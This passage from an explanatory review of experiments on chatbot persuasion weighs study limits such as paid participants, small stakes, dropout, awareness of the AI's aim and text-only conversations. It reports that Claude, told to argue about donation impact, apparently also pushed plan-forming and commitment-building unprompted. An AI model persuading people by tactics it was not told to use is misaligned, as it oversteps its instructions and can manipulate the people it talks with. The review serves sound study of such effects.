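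The pattern of the ratings supports this caution. Claude's instructions concerned the impact of donations, but its lead on the questions about impact was only the third largest, at 10.3 points. It had larger leads on helping people form a plan (15.0) and on building commitment (12.6). Claude may have used these tactics without being told to, or people may have rated it generously because they found it persuasive. The questionnaire can't show which explanation is right, or whether feeling or reasoning led people to give.

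The same caution applies to the petition experiment, where the most effective prompt, mega, also scored high on nearly every mechanism.

### Paid participants, small stakes and text

Researchers paid volunteers to take part in all these experiments, so it is hard to predict effects on people who would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. If only one person in 50 would hold a 14-minute conversation, an effect of 12.9 points would move the population's average opinion by about a quarter of a point, and the 1.9 points that remained months later would move it by 0.04. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside a study, people also hear rival messages and can ignore the chatbot.

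Pay doesn't explain all of the participants' attention, however. Those in *Levers* could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they continued for seven on average. Most experiments have measured opinion immediately after a single conversation, but repeated conversations might sustain an effect that fades after one. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset from a study in which people discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, could help researchers examine this.

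The actions were also small. Giving away part of a £1 bonus or entering an email address takes less conviction than changing a vote or setting up a monthly donation. People may think harder about larger decisions, which could change how persuasive evidence is relative to emotional appeals.

Dropout can distort both the immediate and the later results. About 31% of the people who had discussed policies in the expert-human experiments didn't answer the follow-up. If the AI's effect had disappeared among them, the average effect would be 1.3 points instead of 1.9. People who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human returned at similar rates, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage remained under several assumptions about the missing people.

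In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, dropout was less even across groups. After starting the conversation, 5.1% of people in the standard group left, compared with 2.4% in the control group and 0.8% of those who got a single message. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the estimated effect of the standard conversation fell only from about 13.1 points to 12.5.

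Participants may also have guessed the purpose of a study, and in Lin and colleagues' election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason for doubting that the effects would be the same in real politics. This knowledge could bias the results in either direction, by making people more cooperative or more resistant. In *Just the facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points when people knew the AI's aim in advance and by 10.9 when they didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but the warning could also have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points.

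Finally, every conversation was written and between strangers. This matters for comparisons of emotion and evidence, because a speaker can express fear or sympathy through tone of voice without changing a word. Canvassers who normally work face to face may have been less effective when typing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies that found only a small advantage for political video over text, and no gain in persuasion from attentive, non-judgmental listening in video conversations. But those studies didn't test AI voices, or appeals from someone the listener already trusts.
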